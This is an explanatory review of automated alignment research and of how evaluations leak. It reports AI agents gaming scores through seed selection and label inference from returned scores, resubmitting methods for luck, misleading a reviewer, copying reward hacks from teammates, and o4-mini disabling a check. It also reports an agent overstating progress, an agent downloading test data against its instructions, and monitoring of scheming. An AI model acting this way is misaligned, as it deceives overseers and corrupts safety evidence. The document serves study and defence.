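One advantage of synthetic tests is that newly generated items can't have been in a model's training data. Yuan and colleagues found that some models did relatively worse on nearly all the generated tests than on the human-made ones, and traced this to contamination of the human-made tests. But the items have to be new in substance as well as wording. Muse Spark's quality judge flagged two of the generated tasks as well-known programming bugs that the solvers had probably memorized.

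The answers can also be exact if they follow from how the items were made. BAITBENCH generated its own data, so it could calculate how well an honest model could do. HackBench inserted cheating into real agent logs, so it knew where the cheating was. This advantage disappears if a model writes a question and then supplies its own answer.

Designers can also control the difficulty, for example by weakening a signal in steps to find where a method starts to fail. They need to choose those steps before seeing any results, or report every step they tried. The agent that weakened its slip signal would have had a useful finding if it had reported accuracy at every strength, instead of treating one weak setting as a refutation.

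To support a claim about the real world, the simulator also has to include departures from the method's assumptions. The MiniMax agent could have added a drifting baseline or a second decay that its formula couldn't fit, and compared the fitting step with an ordinary noise filter. It could also have tested the method on a small set of real signals. With 50 of them, the standard error of the difference between 40% and 68.8% is about 10 points, so a gain as large as the one it reported would probably have been visible.

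## Automated alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, and AI agents now do some of it. An inflated score can do more harm here than in most fields, because a developer may rely on it when deciding whether a model is safe to release. Anthropic has run two large experiments with what it calls automated alignment researchers (AARs), Claude agents that propose methods, test them and choose what to try next. The later experiment had much stronger safeguards, but Claude models still did much of the judging.

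### A weak teacher and a stronger student

People may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues studied a small version of this problem. A weak model labels training examples, sometimes wrongly, and a stronger model learns from those labels. The aim is to find a training method that makes the stronger model perform much better than the weak one.

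The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion. In the main task, they had to say which of two chatbot answers was better. The researchers measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (*a*(student) − *a*(teacher)) / (*a*(ceiling) − *a*(teacher))

Here *a* is accuracy on held-out test items, and the ceiling is the same student trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and 1 means it matches the ceiling. Suppose the teacher is 60% accurate and the ceiling is 80%. A PGR of 0.23 corresponds to 64.6% accuracy and a PGR of 0.97 to 79.4%. Dividing by the gap also magnifies chance variation, since one percentage point of accuracy gained by luck would add 0.05 to the PGR.

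In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best result was 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then worked in parallel, each starting from a different and deliberately vague research direction. They posted findings to a shared forum and exchanged code. After five days and 800 combined hours, their best method reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Agents without assigned directions made less progress but reached almost three times the human result.

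The comparison doesn't isolate research skill, because the people tuned four known methods while the agents could try anything and submit it for scoring any number of times.

### What the returned scores gave away

Wen and colleagues removed the correct labels for both training and test data from the agents' working environment. Agents sent their predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR score. Every score still revealed some information about the labels.

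In an extreme case, an agent trained models from many random seeds, kept the one with the best test score, and used it to train the next generation. Picking the best of many attempts inflates the score, and each round added to that inflation. Agents also compared returned scores to work out the labels of a few test items they were unsure about. On a test of 1,000 items, five such labels could raise accuracy by at most half a percentage point, so the choice of seeds was probably the larger problem.

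Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions in effect turned their test set into a validation set. Limiting submissions prevented these tricks only when the limit was extremely strict, around ten submissions across hundreds of hours of research. Under any practical limit, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and used the same tricks. The 0.97 therefore includes an unknown amount of luck.

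The agents found other shortcuts in the mathematics and coding tasks, where they had to judge whether a solution was correct. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so one agent ignored the teacher and had the student choose that answer. In coding, agents ran the programs to check whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups were more often correct. None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified such entries. Wen and colleagues used the chat task for the main search because it was harder to exploit.

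### Transfer to other tasks and a production model

The team next applied two methods from the chat task to mathematics and coding, allowing new settings but no other changes to the methods. The best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made results worse in coding. That method relied heavily on the student's own untrained predictions, which were much weaker for code.

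These results are better evidence than the original 0.97 because the agents developed the methods on different data. Changing only the test items would have been a weaker check. Wen and colleagues set aside newer mathematics problems and harder coding problems to test generalization, but methods that exploited patterns in the datasets did well on those too.

The team also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The method raised the score on a held-out test by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had reached a PGR of 0.78 on the chat task. The method estimates which of the teacher's labels are wrong, partly from the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and those preferences were too weak on the production data. The researchers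 had tried only one simple way of eliciting them. The failure is a warning that the agents' methods may not transfer to production training, but it is weak evidence of how the 0.97 method would have done.

### Ten alignment failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) closed several of these gaps. Teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents each worked on one of ten problems, such as deception, compliance with disguised harmful requests, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). The agents trained small open-weight models with 2 to 7 billion parameters, which took about half an hour on one graphics processor for each method. A run lasted up to 48 hours.

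Three to five public benchmarks measured each failure. For benchmark *b*, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

The baseline is the untrained model's score. The team combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which gives a lower score when progress is uneven. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% of three gaps scores 40%, compared with 57% under an ordinary average. If any benchmark fails to improve, the combined score is zero.

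Before training a model, an agent had to write a short paper describing its method, without results. The system froze that text and later published it with the score, so the agent couldn't invent a new rationale afterward. A Claude Opus 4.8 monitor then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data, or that trained on text from Claude or any model larger than the one being trained. Another monitor checked that the code matched the paper, and any later edit required new approval.

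A separate evaluator loaded the trained model, ran the tests and returned only overall figures for each benchmark. Submitting a model instead of a list of predictions makes it much harder to infer individual labels. The evaluator also stored a hidden benchmark under a user account whose files the agents had no permission to read.

The agents improved the combined score on all ten failures. The top method for each failure also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, and they acknowledge that this made it a validation set for that choice. The chosen methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

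Using several benchmarks was important. When one team optimized a single test of prompt injection (hidden instructions in the material a model reads), its best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that test. On two related tests, it closed 2.0% of the gap on one and widened the gap on the other by 11.9%. Similarly, three teams each optimized a single jailbreak benchmark, and their best methods averaged almost no change on the refusal benchmarks the teams hadn't optimized.

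The checks on general ability were looser. Anthropic wrote in its summary that Claude found fixes "without degrading capabilities", but scores on IFEval, a test of instruction following, fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The check rejected a method only if the drop was clearly larger than chance would produce, which with 200 prompts meant roughly 11 to 13 points. If the fixes had no effect on IFEval scores and the ten results were independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Some of the results share a base model, so the true odds are less extreme, but the pattern suggests that the fixes did weaken instruction following.

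### How the agents compared with people, and how often they cheated

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 alignment researchers, who had up to eight hours for each idea and couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people had worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that taking the best of roughly 150 scored methods biases the agents' result upward. They don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that researchers at leading laboratories might have produced stronger ideas.

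One of Anthropic's charts makes the agents' lead over people look larger than it was. It shows agents closing 85% of the deception gap and people closing 20%, but the 85% is an average of the best method from each of several runs, while the 20% is an average over the proposals of six researchers. Anthropic also says Claude's best deception method performed 20% better than the best human proposal. Claude closed 82% of the gap in the main run, so the best human method would have closed between 62% and 68%, depending on whether the 20% means percentage points or a relative improvement.

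After each run, a Claude monitor read the agents' full logs, including their reasoning, and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the suspicious ones. They found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it had built training data that imitated a benchmark's format, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer about a banned plan. Some attempts involved more than one of these. One lucky rerun reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none of the 39 became a reported method.

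The 39 cases are only those in which Claude recognized cheating by Claude, so the true number may be higher. Chen and colleagues point out that these agents weren't trying hard to evade detection. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

### Claude as researcher, auditor and judge

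The final test in the August study was Petri, an automated behavioral audit that Anthropic released in October 2025. A researcher writes a short instruction describing what to investigate. An auditor model turns this into a scenario and talks to the model being tested, playing the user and simulating any tools. A judge model then scores the transcript. Chen and colleagues' judge scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for its worst behavior, where lower is safer.

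Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge. Claude models therefore proposed the methods, approved the code, invented the audit scenarios and graded the results. If they all overlook the same kind of deception, the methods won't address it, the scenarios won't provoke it and the judge won't penalize it.

Several details in the study limit this concern. The trained models came from other developers, so the judge wasn't grading text from its own model family. The ban on training with Claude's text also reduces the risk of preference leakage, in which a judge favors a model trained on the judge's own writing. About 74% of the methods used text generated by the model being trained. The agents never saw Petri scores during the main experiments, so they couldn't tune their methods to raise them. Some of the public benchmarks used fixed rules or answer probabilities instead of an AI judge.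 People also inspected about 25 examples and 25 responses from each benchmark before accepting it.

Petri also told the researchers something the benchmark scores did not. For two failures, they audited methods from different places on the leaderboard, with 100 conversations for each:

| Method's place on the leaderboard | Deception, Petri score | Prompt injection, Petri score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
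| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Nearly all the improvement came from reaching the middle of the leaderboard. Further optimization may have raised benchmark scores more than it improved the behavior they were meant to measure. Chen and colleagues also suggest that the small models may have reached their limit, or that the gains may have continued too slowly for this test to detect. They can't distinguish between these explanations with four methods per failure.

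Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used auditor models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and judge models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. This mix reduces the influence of any one model family, although models from different companies still share many errors. Anthropic later handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs to keep it independent of any AI laboratory, but a researcher can still choose the same model as both auditor and judge.

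### When the audit is the score to beat

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a weaker model could align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that lacked most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. It tested more than 50 solutions over about 60 hours. The best one used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

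Here Petri was the score that the agent optimized, so it could no longer serve as an independent test:

| | Main experiments | Opus 4.8 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Model being trained | Small models from other developers | Early Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Score being optimized | Public benchmarks | Petri |
| Final comparison | Hidden benchmark and Petri | Petri |

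The 65% is the best result from more than 50 attempts, measured on the same audit that guided them, so some of it may come from luck or from fitting the way this judge scores. The released model wasn't trained to get the highest score in this experiment, but its 72% isn't fully independent either, because Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. If the judge generally favors Claude's style, that would probably help both versions and change the difference between them much less than their absolute scores.

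In two related experiments, twelve Claude agents spent a week optimizing Petri scores on each of two larger open-weight models, trying to improve ten kinds of behavior at once. On the smaller model, GLM-4-32B, the highest-scoring version reached 48.0 on a combined scale where 100 is perfect, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed every check scored 21.6. Of 73 rejected versions, 69 failed the check for excessive refusal.

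These checks, which the researchers had set up in advance, caught an easy way to raise the score. For Opus 4.8, the researchers also rejected solutions that made the model refuse harmless requests more often, show more awareness that it was being tested, or become significantly worse on any of the ten failures. But the refusal and awareness ratings came from asking the judge extra questions about the same conversations, so they miss whatever the judge misses. In the two open-weight runs, a fixed rule that didn't use the judge also counted answers that were shorter than three words or very repetitive, because a model that produces nonsense can otherwise look harmless. This rule can't detect a fluent answer that misleads the judge.

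The awareness check can also miss a model that recognizes a test and behaves better without saying so. In the Petri 2.0 work, the rate at which Claude models mentioned being tested fell by a median of 47.3% when scenarios were more realistic, but Anthropic had no concrete evidence about unspoken awareness.

Chen and colleagues describe the Opus result as early and limited to the ten failures they measured. They did not test whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A natural next test would be to audit both versions of Opus using different scenarios and judges that the agent had never optimized against.

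### The case against trusting automated alignment research

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) argue that automated research could convince a developer that a dangerous model is safe even if no agent intends to deceive anyone. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents helps assess the next by estimating the probability that the new model is scheming, or covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model.

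Some tasks in alignment research have clear answers, such as checking whether a program runs. Other tasks are harder to judge, and on some, human judgment is systematically wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call these "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks". One example is deciding what a low score on an honesty test implies about how a much more capable model will behave in real use.

People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and revealing to the tested model what the test is about. Agents can also produce more research than people have time to review, and future systems may rely on arguments that people can't follow.

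In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes. Alignment researchers can't always wait for that, because the most direct test of a powerful model is to deploy it and see whether it causes harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, an essay by Charlie Griffin of the same institute, describes this as a trade-off between how direct feedback is and how safe it is to obtain.

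The problem could get worse if agents start designing the metrics themselves. People designed PGR, and agents then optimized for it. A hidden flaw in a metric designed by agents would affect every later study that uses it.

Chen and colleagues reply that research on well-measured failures is safer to automate. Benchmarks chosen in advance determine whether a method works, so an agent doesn't have to persuade a person with a plausible argument. They accept that this doesn't apply to research that is hard to supervise, and that new or rare failures may have no benchmark.

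The reply is convincing for narrow questions, such as whether a method improved a model's score on a hidden test. It is less convincing on whether the model will behave well in use, which is what developers ultimately care about. The prompt injection team had a clear score to optimize and still found a method that failed on related tests. In this study, people chose the benchmarks and decided what the results meant. Bowkis and colleagues think these kinds of judgment will be the hardest to hand over.

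### Ten audits with the weight of two

A developer can combine individually sound results badly. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a model isn't scheming. If the developer treats the papers as independent, the risk looks low, but the true risk is much higher if all ten rely on the same mistaken theory of how agents behave. Papers can also share errors because the agents that produced them have the same weights or training data, or because their human reviewers have the same biases.

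The formula for votes by related judges also applies to audits. If the errors of any two audits have a correlation of 0.5, ten audits are equivalent to only 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 1.8, independent ones. If each audit is typically off by 10 points, the average of these ten would be off by about 7.4 points, compared with about 3.2 for ten independent audits. Adding more audits barely helps, since a hundred would be equivalent to 1.98 independent ones, and no number could be equivalent to more than two.

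Correlated errors between audits can have a large effect on a safety estimate. Suppose a developer initially thinks a model is as likely to be scheming as not, and each audit alone would double the odds that it isn't. Ten independent audits would raise those odds to 1,024 to 1, leaving a risk of about 0.1%. If the audits' errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.5, the odds rise only to about 3.5 to 1, leaving a risk of 22%. A correlation of 0.5 isn't extreme, since the forecasting errors of three leading models were even more strongly correlated.

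A bias that all the audits share is a different problem, because it never averages out. Write each estimate as

estimateᵢ = truth + *b* + *e*ᵢ

where *b* is the shared bias and *e*ᵢ is the error particular to audit *i*. More audits shrink the average of the *e*ᵢ, at least down to the limit above, but leave *b* unchanged. Suppose a model deceives users in 12% of conversations and the judge misses a third of those cases. The estimates will center on 8% whether there are ten audits or a thousand, and their agreement will make the wrong figure look reliable.

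The error margins in the August study have the same limitation. For the median deception method, 100 Petri conversations gave a score of 5.42 with a margin of 0.64. That margin covers differences between conversations, not a bias in Claude's judgment. If Claude is equally lenient toward the trained and untrained models, the bias cancels when the researchers compare them, but it remains when someone uses the trained model's score by itself to argue that the model is safe.

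A developer could give AI-written research less weight. This would reduce overconfidence, but the right discount depends on the correlation, which may be unknown. Bowkis and colleagues add that the correlation can change suddenly. For example, if a new model learns to resist its own training, every paper that assumed it couldn't would fail at once. Selecting a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine. But the developer would then have to trust whoever selected them, which under this plan might be another agent.

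### Shortcuts that spread between agents

Errors can also become correlated because agents read each other's work, and a shared forum can spread a shortcut as easily as a good idea. In both Anthropic experiments, the agents shared findings and code. Sharing seems to help, since removing the forum in the sycophancy task lowered the best score from 23.3% to 17.1% of the gap, but the comparison had only one run per condition.

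In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested agents on programming problems in which one of the visible tests was wrong. Correct code failed that test, and the instructions forbade code written specially to pass it. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the problem. Most of the 17 experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. When they worked in teams, a shared record showed them the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

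Some agents also cheated without seeing an example. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team agents cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of the agents working alone with that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and instructions without the sentence. Telling agents how a scorer works may therefore be enough to encourage them to exploit it.

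Rejecting a cheat reduced further cheating but didn't stop it. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, the cheating rate fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted label as permission, while the code shows them how to pass, even if it was rejected.

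Warnings worked better if they came early. After an honest teammate posted a warning, 20% of agents cheated when the record didn't show whether the cheat had been accepted, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted.

The habit of cheating carried over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Agents got a second problem with an empty record. In the same conversation, 70% of those whose first record had shown an accepted cheat cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. This is mildly reassuring about the August study, where agents began each attempt in a new session with a file of notes, although they could still read the shared forum.

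Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabeled work of six neighbors. Among agents with a cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But the spread of cheating depended on the problem, and none of the 3,055 agents given a second problem cheated.

These rates may not apply to teams of Claude agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. However, Vaid cites work by Hu and colleagues in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did. In most of Vaid's experiments, Vaid planted the first cheat, and honest code could never pass every test. In alignment research, an honest method can raise the score, which may make shortcuts less tempting.

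## Checks built into the pipeline before a result exists

If a team finds a leak only after the inflated score has guided later experiments, it has to redo those experiments. Checks built into the pipeline can stop a run sooner. Each check needs a definite input, a calculation and a result that halts the run. Each check also misses some faults.

An invented example shows how much such checks can change a reported number. A laboratory asks an agent to build a sycophancy detector, which reads a conversation and decides whether the chatbot gave in to a user's mistaken belief. The agent has a large model, M, write 3,000 scenarios in four wordings each and label every scenario. M calls half of them sycophantic. The agent then fine-tunes a smaller model from M's family on most of the 12,000 conversations, tries 40 versions on 500 randomly held-out ones, and reports the best score, 95%. The checks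 lower that figure in steps:

| Result in the invented project | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's first report | 95% |
| All wordings of a scenario on one side of the split | 90% |
| Version chosen on validation data and scored once on a hidden test | 88% |
| 400 of the hidden test's conversations, with human labels | 76% (±4) |
| 400 new conversations with real users, with human labels | 68% (±5) |

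### The provenance test

A provenance test starts from a record of what produced each label, test item and verdict. The team turns the record into a graph, with an arrow from each input to whatever it helped produce, and searches it:

1. Mark the scored system, its base model and every model that wrote or labeled its training data.
2. From each test label, test item and verdict, follow the arrows backward to all the sources.
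3. Stop the run if this search reaches a marked model by any route except the outputs that the system hands in.
4. Stop it if one source item leads to both training and test data, or if a test score leads to a choice between versions.
5. Stop it if a label, item or verdict has no recorded source.

Step 1 has to include more than the detector, because M labeled both the training data and the test data. No arrow runs from the detector to the test labels, so a search for the detector alone would miss this problem.

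The search also shows that almost every test conversation has another wording in the training data, and that the version to report was chosen from the 40 by test score. The team can fix the split immediately by keeping all four wordings of a scenario on the same side of it, which lowers the best score from 95% to 90%.

The team has to decide how far back the marking goes. Most language models learned from much of the same web text, so counting that text as a shared source would stop nearly every run. If the team ignores it, the test can pass a labeler that comes from another company but makes many of the same mistakes as the detector.

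The record itself may also be incomplete or wrong. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes four measures for auditing the claims that research agents make, including provenance coverage (the share of claims with a complete traceable path) and provenance soundness (whether the cited sources support the claims). Labels need both coverage and soundness too, since even a complete record might name a person as the source of a label when that person only clicked "accept" on M's suggestion.

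*Autonomous Research Agents* notes that tools for recording provenance exist but that agents decide whether to use them and often don't. It is safer for the pipeline's own software to write the record. Wen and colleagues kept important logs outside their agents' working environment so that the agents couldn't delete them by accident.

One team redid part of a project after an audit of its provenance record. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system that saves every query, file and version of the code. In a project to predict how mutations affect proteins, an AI auditor with access to this record traced some stored predictions to test data that the agent had downloaded against its instructions, and identified the round in which this happened. The team went back to the saved state from the end of round 5, blocked the relevant web addresses, isolated the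 system files and ran the later rounds again. Further audits found no more access to test data. Without the leaked data, the rebuilt model still ranked third among 113 methods.

The record also made auditing much more accurate. When Queen and colleagues planted false claims in the system's reports, their best auditor identified them with an F1 of 0.965 using the record and 0.268 using the report alone.

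### Labels and scorer outside the agent's reach

To isolate the scoring, a team puts the test labels and the scorer on a separate machine or under an account that the agent can't use. The team then tries to read the labels and change the scorer from inside the agent's environment. If either attempt succeeds, the run doesn't start.

CAISI now runs its coding tests entirely offline. For cybersecurity tests, it allows agents to install software packages and visit a short list of websites. It also recommends removing files that reveal solutions, protecting the files used in scoring, and adding tests that the agent doesn't know about.

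Protecting the scoring files has worked against direct tampering. CAISI found that five models had tried to change the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a bug-fixing benchmark. None of these attempts succeeded, because the scorer restores the original tests before grading. But o4-mini still passed five tasks with code that wouldn't have worked as a real repair. In one case, it disabled a failing check in the software instead of fixing the bug. Restoring the tests can't prevent this, because the agent is supposed to edit the software. Hidden tests with different values might catch it.

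A team can also search everything the agent sees for signs of leaked answers. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) requires this before any scored run, along with a check that the agent doesn't recognize the test its task came from. Across seven tasks, a deliberately oversensitive search produced 348 hits, and people who read them found no real leaks. Agents had often used the phrase "ground truth" for examples they had made up themselves. At two minutes per hit, reading all 348 would take almost 12 hours.

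Hiding the labels doesn't help much if the agent can recreate them. In the invented project, an agent that receives the test conversations can ask M to label them again. The team therefore has the agent submit the trained detector, and a separate service runs it on conversations the agent never sees. The service must also limit what it reports back, since Wen and colleagues' agents worked out labels from returned scores alone. The Ladder, for example, does this by publishing a new score only for a clear improvement.

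Park and Choi (2026), in *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?*, ran a small pilot that shows why the score should come from outside the agent's own account. An agent worked on an open-ended task, and simulated users determined whether each change helped. The agent had no access to these users. It described its change as an improvement in all 54 cycles, but 56% of the cycles brought no gain or made things worse. A strong AI judge read the full work, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but 44% of the changes it accepted made results worse, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. On another task, where the work itself showed whether it had succeeded, the judge accepted no false progress.

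### A written plan

The team also writes down how it will evaluate the detector before anyone sees a test score. In the invented project, the plan has four parts:

- The agent may try as many versions as it likes, but must choose one by its validation score.
- The service scores that version once on 500 hidden scenarios. The score is the average of the detector's accuracy on sycophantic and on other conversations.
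- People label 400 of those conversations, and later 400 new ones.
- The laboratory will use the detector only if it scores at least 80% on the new ones.

The team stores a dated copy of the plan where the agent can't edit it. After the run, a program compares the plan with the log. If they differ, the result can't be reported as a planned test, though it can still be reported as an exploratory finding.

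The agent starts over without its old notes or the 500 hidden scenarios. The version it chooses this time scores 88%, compared with 90% before. Luck alone could explain the difference. If 40 equally good versions had errors as correlated as those of the image classifiers in Mania and colleagues' study, the highest-scoring one would gain about 1.9 points by luck on 500 items.

This is a form of preregistration, in which researchers commit to their methods before collecting data. Leech and colleagues point out that evaluation is easier to preregister than model design, because model design is too unpredictable. A plan can therefore fix the scoring and leave the design open. In its second alignment study, Anthropic went further and froze a description of each method before training.

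NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends having even the draft report of results reviewed and approved before testing begins. It also divides test items into three separate sets: a handful for exploring, typically 70% to 80% for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20% to 30% for the final score. With these percentages, a small test can have too few items for the final score. If a test has 500 items, a 20% share is 100, and the margin of error can reach almost 10 percentage points.

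Following a plan doesn't correct a bad choice in it. The detector's plan would have been just as easy to follow if M's labels had been its final standard.

### Negative controls

A negative control is a run in which a sound pipeline should find nothing. The team can shuffle the labels before the first step and then rerun the whole pipeline. It can also replace the conversations with random text but keep the labels, row numbers and file order. A score clearly above chance in either case means information is leaking through an improper route, and the run stops.

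A trivial predictor shows how much of the score requires real ability. In the invented project, always answering "not sycophantic" scores 50%, and a program that only counts phrases such as "you're right" scores 79%. The detector scores 88%, which is 9 points better than counting phrases.

| Control in the invented project | Score | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Original split, labels shuffled one conversation at a time | 50% | None |
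| Original split, labels shuffled one scenario at a time | 84% | Wordings of one scenario on both sides |
| Repaired split, labels shuffled, best of 40 versions on the test | 55% | Selection on the test set |
| Random text in place of conversations | 50% | None |
| Phrase counter, real labels | 79% | M's sycophantic replies share a recognizable style |

The first two rows differ because the shuffle has to preserve how conversations are grouped into scenarios. If each conversation gets its own random label, the four wordings of a scenario no longer share an answer, so remembering one doesn't help the detector predict the others. This removes the leak along with the real signal. If all four wordings get the same random label, the detector can still find a test conversation's answer in its training data.

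Luck alone would produce the 55% in the third row. On 500 yes-or-no items, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and the best of 40 independent guessers averages 2.16 standard deviations above 50%, or about 55%.

*BAITBENCH* used this kind of control to test the agents themselves. In its coin-flip task, the correct conclusion was that there was nothing to find.

A permutation test turns a shuffle into a p-value, the chance of a score at least this high if the predictions had no relation to the labels. The team shuffles the labels *B* times, counts the number of shuffles *b* that score at least as high as the real labels, and computes

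*p* = (1 + *b*) / (1 + *B*)

The added 1s count the real label order as one of the possible orders, so *p* can never be zero. In the invented project, the team keeps the detector's 500 predictions fixed and shuffles the test labels 999 times. No shuffle reaches 88%, so *p* is 1/1,000, or 0.001.

That calculation takes seconds but tests only the finished predictions. To test the whole pipeline, the team must repeat training and selection after each shuffle. With 19 shuffles, the lowest possible *p* is 0.05. If each of the 40 versions takes half an hour to train, 19 shuffles take 380 hours of computing and 999 take almost 20,000. A team might reasonably run a few full shuffles to look for leaks without trying to calculate a very small p-value.

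Shuffling the labels exposes steps that misuse the labels themselves, such as selecting features on all the data before the split. It misses several other faults:

- **Memorized answers.** A model that learned the real test answers in pretraining gets no benefit from them once the labels are random, so it looks clean.
- **Features recorded after the outcome.** A patient's length of stay helps predict the real outcome but not a shuffled one.
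- **Shared mistakes.** The detector's real skill and the errors it has in common with M both disappear in the shuffle. The control gives 50% whether M's labels are good or bad.
- **A judge that favors its own family.** Randomly swapping the names of two models in each comparison can show that one model's lead is more than luck. Better answers and a biased judge would both produce such a lead.

The detector's p-value of 0.001 is therefore correct but says only that its answers are related to M's labels.

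### A sample with human labels

To find out whether those labels are right, people label a random sample of the test conversations without seeing M's labels or the detector's answers. For *n* conversations and a score of *p*, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest at a score of 50%, where it is ±9.8 points with 100 labels, ±4.9 with 400 and ±2.5 with 1,600. Halving the margin therefore takes four times as many labels.

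In the invented project, people also label half of the 400 conversations sycophantic. The detector matches M's labels on 352 conversations (88%) but the human labels on only 304 (76%, ±4.2). M mislabeled 80 conversations, and the detector made the same mistake on 64 of them. A provenance test could show that M might be a problem, but only the human labels show that M added 12 points to the detector's score.

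If two people each spend two minutes on every conversation, labeling 400 conversations takes about 27 hours of work, plus time to settle disagreements. Prediction-powered inference can combine the human labels with M's to narrow the margin of error somewhat. NAAIMES suggests this method for AI judges and recommends that evaluators compare a judge's verdicts with human ones on a representative sample.

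A sample of 400 can miss rare failures. If the detector fails in a particular way in one conversation out of 200, there is a 13% chance that the sample contains no example of it. People can also all miss the same failure, for instance if none of them knows enough medicine to notice that a chatbot has agreed with a false claim about a drug. The sample also contains only conversations that M wrote.

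### A fresh test set

For a fresh test set, the team collects new items after finalizing the method and scores the method on them once. The agent can't have trained on these items or used them to choose between versions. If the items come from real use, they also test whether the method works outside the data used to develop it.

Wen and colleagues recommend testing agents' methods on entirely new datasets, because the problems they had set aside from their own datasets didn't expose methods that relied on quirks of the data.

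To test the detector, the laboratory collects 400 conversations between real users and a chatbot. People judge 100 of them sycophantic. The detector flags 62 of these (62%) and correctly passes 222 of the other 300 (74%). Its score under the plan is the average of the two percentages, 68%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. The plan requires 80%, well above this score, so the laboratory doesn't use the detector.

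Plain accuracy would have been higher, at 71%, but still below the 75% that comes from labeling every conversation "not sycophantic". The earlier tests had equal numbers of both classes, so the two measures gave the same result there.

The drop from 76% to 68% has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true drop could be much smaller. The fresh test also doesn't show why the score fell. Real users may phrase their mistakes differently from M, or the chatbot may give in more subtly. If the team studies the errors and changes the detector, these 400 conversations become validation data, and the next version needs a new test set.

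A fresh test also doesn't help if a related model labels it. If M had labeled the new conversations, the detector could have received credit for the same mistakes as before.

### What current guidance asks for

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed reporting checklist for research of this kind. Nineteen researchers from computer science, mathematics, social science and health research agreed on its 32 items, which are divided into eight sections and range from study design to whether the results apply elsewhere. Authors have to justify their claim that the study is free of the main kinds of leakage, explain their choice of metrics, and report how uncertain the results are. Journals can require the completed checklist, and referees can ask for it.

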